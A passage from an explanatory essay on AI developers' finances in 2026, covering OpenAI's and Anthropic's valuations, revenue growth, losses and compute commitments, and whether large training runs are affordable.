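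Private investors bought shares on the same expectation. OpenAI was worth $1 billion when Khosla invested in 2019. By November 2026 it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off any stock market listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

Anthropic went public first, on 19 November, in the largest initial public offering on record. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a sale of 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. In 2018 Musk had told OpenAI's leaders that they needed "billions per year immediately" to stay relevant. Eight years later, Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI employees, raised about 81 times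 Microsoft's original investment in OpenAI in a single sale.

Customers have also begun to pay a large part of the cost of compute. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue, meaning recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. The paper notes that technology companies with revenue above $1 billion very rarely double it in a year.

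This revenue is the best evidence against the value claim, that a larger run would not be worth its cost. The commenter who asked in 2021 what anyone had earned from GPT-3 could now be shown revenue from its successors. The evidence is indirect because revenue also depends on good products, later training and the compute that models use while they answer. Sales of a better model therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from a larger run.

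### Whether the losses matter

Sceptics can still point to the developers' finances. Edwards (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s financials have leaked, showing $21 billion in losses* that OpenAI took in $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, put its spending at nearly three dollars for every dollar of revenue. A company losing this much can pay its bills only while investors keep funding it, so one could argue that nobody has yet shown that training at this scale is affordable.

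Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, gives OpenAI's latest revenue and adjusted operating loss. Adding the two only approximates its costs, because the adjusted loss leaves out some expenses.

| OpenAI | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating loss | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
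| Costs (revenue plus loss) | $16.8 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Costs for each dollar of revenue | $2.51 | $2.09 |

Revenue grew by 49% and costs by 24%. If both kept growing at those rates, revenue would overtake costs in about a year. But one quarter is too little evidence of a trend. OpenAI's revenue had grown by only 18% in the second quarter, and at that rate, with costs growing by 24% a quarter, the gap would widen. OpenAI also used "aggressive price cuts" to win customers, according to Dina, so some of the new revenue may bring in little profit.

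OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it would spend about $600 billion on compute over the coming years. In a July presentation, it raised that figure to $856 billion, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. OpenAI also lowered its forecast for cash burn to $278 billion. It was counting on revenue to pay for most of the increase in compute spending.

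Anthropic is much closer to breaking even than OpenAI. In the third quarter it had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion, or about 3%. Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, so the gap between their revenues is smaller than it looks. Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

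Before the share sale, Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* that Anthropic had signed contracts to spend $900 billion on computing and infrastructure in the coming years, including $70 billion in the next twelve months. The total equals about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic itself sold about 956 million of the shares for $79 billion, which would cover the contracts for little more than a year. Ortutay adds that borrowing has become more expensive, partly because lenders fear that AI companies have taken on too much debt without a clear path to profit. Ortutay also reports that people compare the boom with the railway building of the Gilded Age.

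These are good reasons to doubt that spending can keep growing as it has, but they do not support Pesenti's claim, which was about single experiments. Less than three days of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have paid for a training run as expensive as Grok 4's. The open question in 2026 is whether companies can afford to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on all their computing, a far higher limit than anyone at Facebook had in mind.

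If outside funding had stopped, the two companies would also have fared very differently. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was well above the nearly $10 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure, so it could have kept its machines running with small savings elsewhere. OpenAI planned to spend an average of $12.5 billion a quarter on compute in 2026, but its best quarter brought in $10 billion, so it would have had to cut back at once.
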